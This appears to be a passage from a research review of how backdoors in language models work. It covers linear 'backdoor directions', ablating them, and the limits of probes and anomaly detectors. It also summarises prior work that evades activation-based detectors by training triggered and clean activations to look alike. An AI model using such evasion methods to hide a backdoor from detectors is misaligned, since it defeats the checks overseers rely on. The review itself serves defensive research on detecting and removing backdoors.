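The models' scores on standard tests fell by less than 1% on average, so general damage to the models doesn't explain the results. By comparison, ordinary fine-tuning on clean data left average success rates of 69% and 65%.

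Kim and colleagues provide the strongest causal evidence that backdoors in language models have a simple linear form. They calculate a separate direction for each layer and edit 23 layers in Gemma, so calling the backdoor "a single direction" overstates its simplicity.

More importantly, they average over the tokens of the response. A model writing "You are stupid!" will have unusual activations whatever caused it to write that. The direction may therefore represent the insult rather than the trigger, and removing it would block the behaviour without affecting the detector. NEEDLE works worst when the attacker's output is a refusal, which is some evidence for this. To check, researchers could calculate the direction from a clean model that has been told to write the insult. If removing that direction from the backdoored model worked just as well, the original direction would have little to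 do with the trigger.

Image networks provide some evidence on the other test. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that removing a backdoor direction from the weights almost always disables the backdoor, but that adding it to clean images or subtracting it from triggered ones has only a moderate effect. The researchers didn't tune the strength of these additions, so the weaker result may not mean much. If that result holds up, the direction is necessary for the backdoor but not enough to produce it.

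These results give the flat-region account some indirect support. They suggest that later layers respond roughly linearly to the backdoor signal, which is close to Zhang and colleagues' idea of a hyperplane between triggered and clean inputs. They don't show that triggered inputs lie on a flat set, as Wang and colleagues' feature-space account requires. Transformers also aren't piecewise linear, because attention multiplies activations by weights that depend on the activations.

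### Signals that accompany the trigger without controlling it

Finding a sign of the trigger inside a model is much easier than finding what controls the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) shows this in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters whose backdoor makes them switch to French. It separates the activations into many features and estimates how much each contributes to French over English. In layer 31 of the larger model, three features ranked among the top 20 on 92%, 92% and 68% of prompts. But a feature in such a late layer can rank highly just because it helps to write French, and changing it may not affect the backdoor.

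Linear probes have a similar problem. In *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), probes detected triggers with over 96% accuracy in three models acting as agents on multi-step tasks. But when the trigger came partway through a task, other probes did better than chance on text from before it appeared. The triggered and normal tasks evidently differed in other ways, so some of the accuracy may come from those differences rather than the backdoor.

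An attacker who controls training can also hide the unusual activations that a backdoor produces. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tested detectors that look for such activations. On a simple trigger, once the model had learned the backdoor well, the detectors ranked a triggered input as more anomalous than a normal one more than 94% of the time. But the paper also cites earlier work that defeated such detectors by penalizing separation between triggered and clean activations during training. Qi and colleagues' image attacks had a similar effect with poisoned data alone.

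The mechanism may also depend on the attacker's goal, since a model can produce a fixed insult while ignoring the rest of the prompt, but has to understand a harmful question to answer it. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* finds that when a trigger makes a model comply with harmful requests, the activations for those requests move towards those for harmless requests. The trigger seems to change how the model classifies the request, which the model then answers in its usual way. This is closer to the next-digit attack on MNIST than to the separate pathway in Gaperon-8B.
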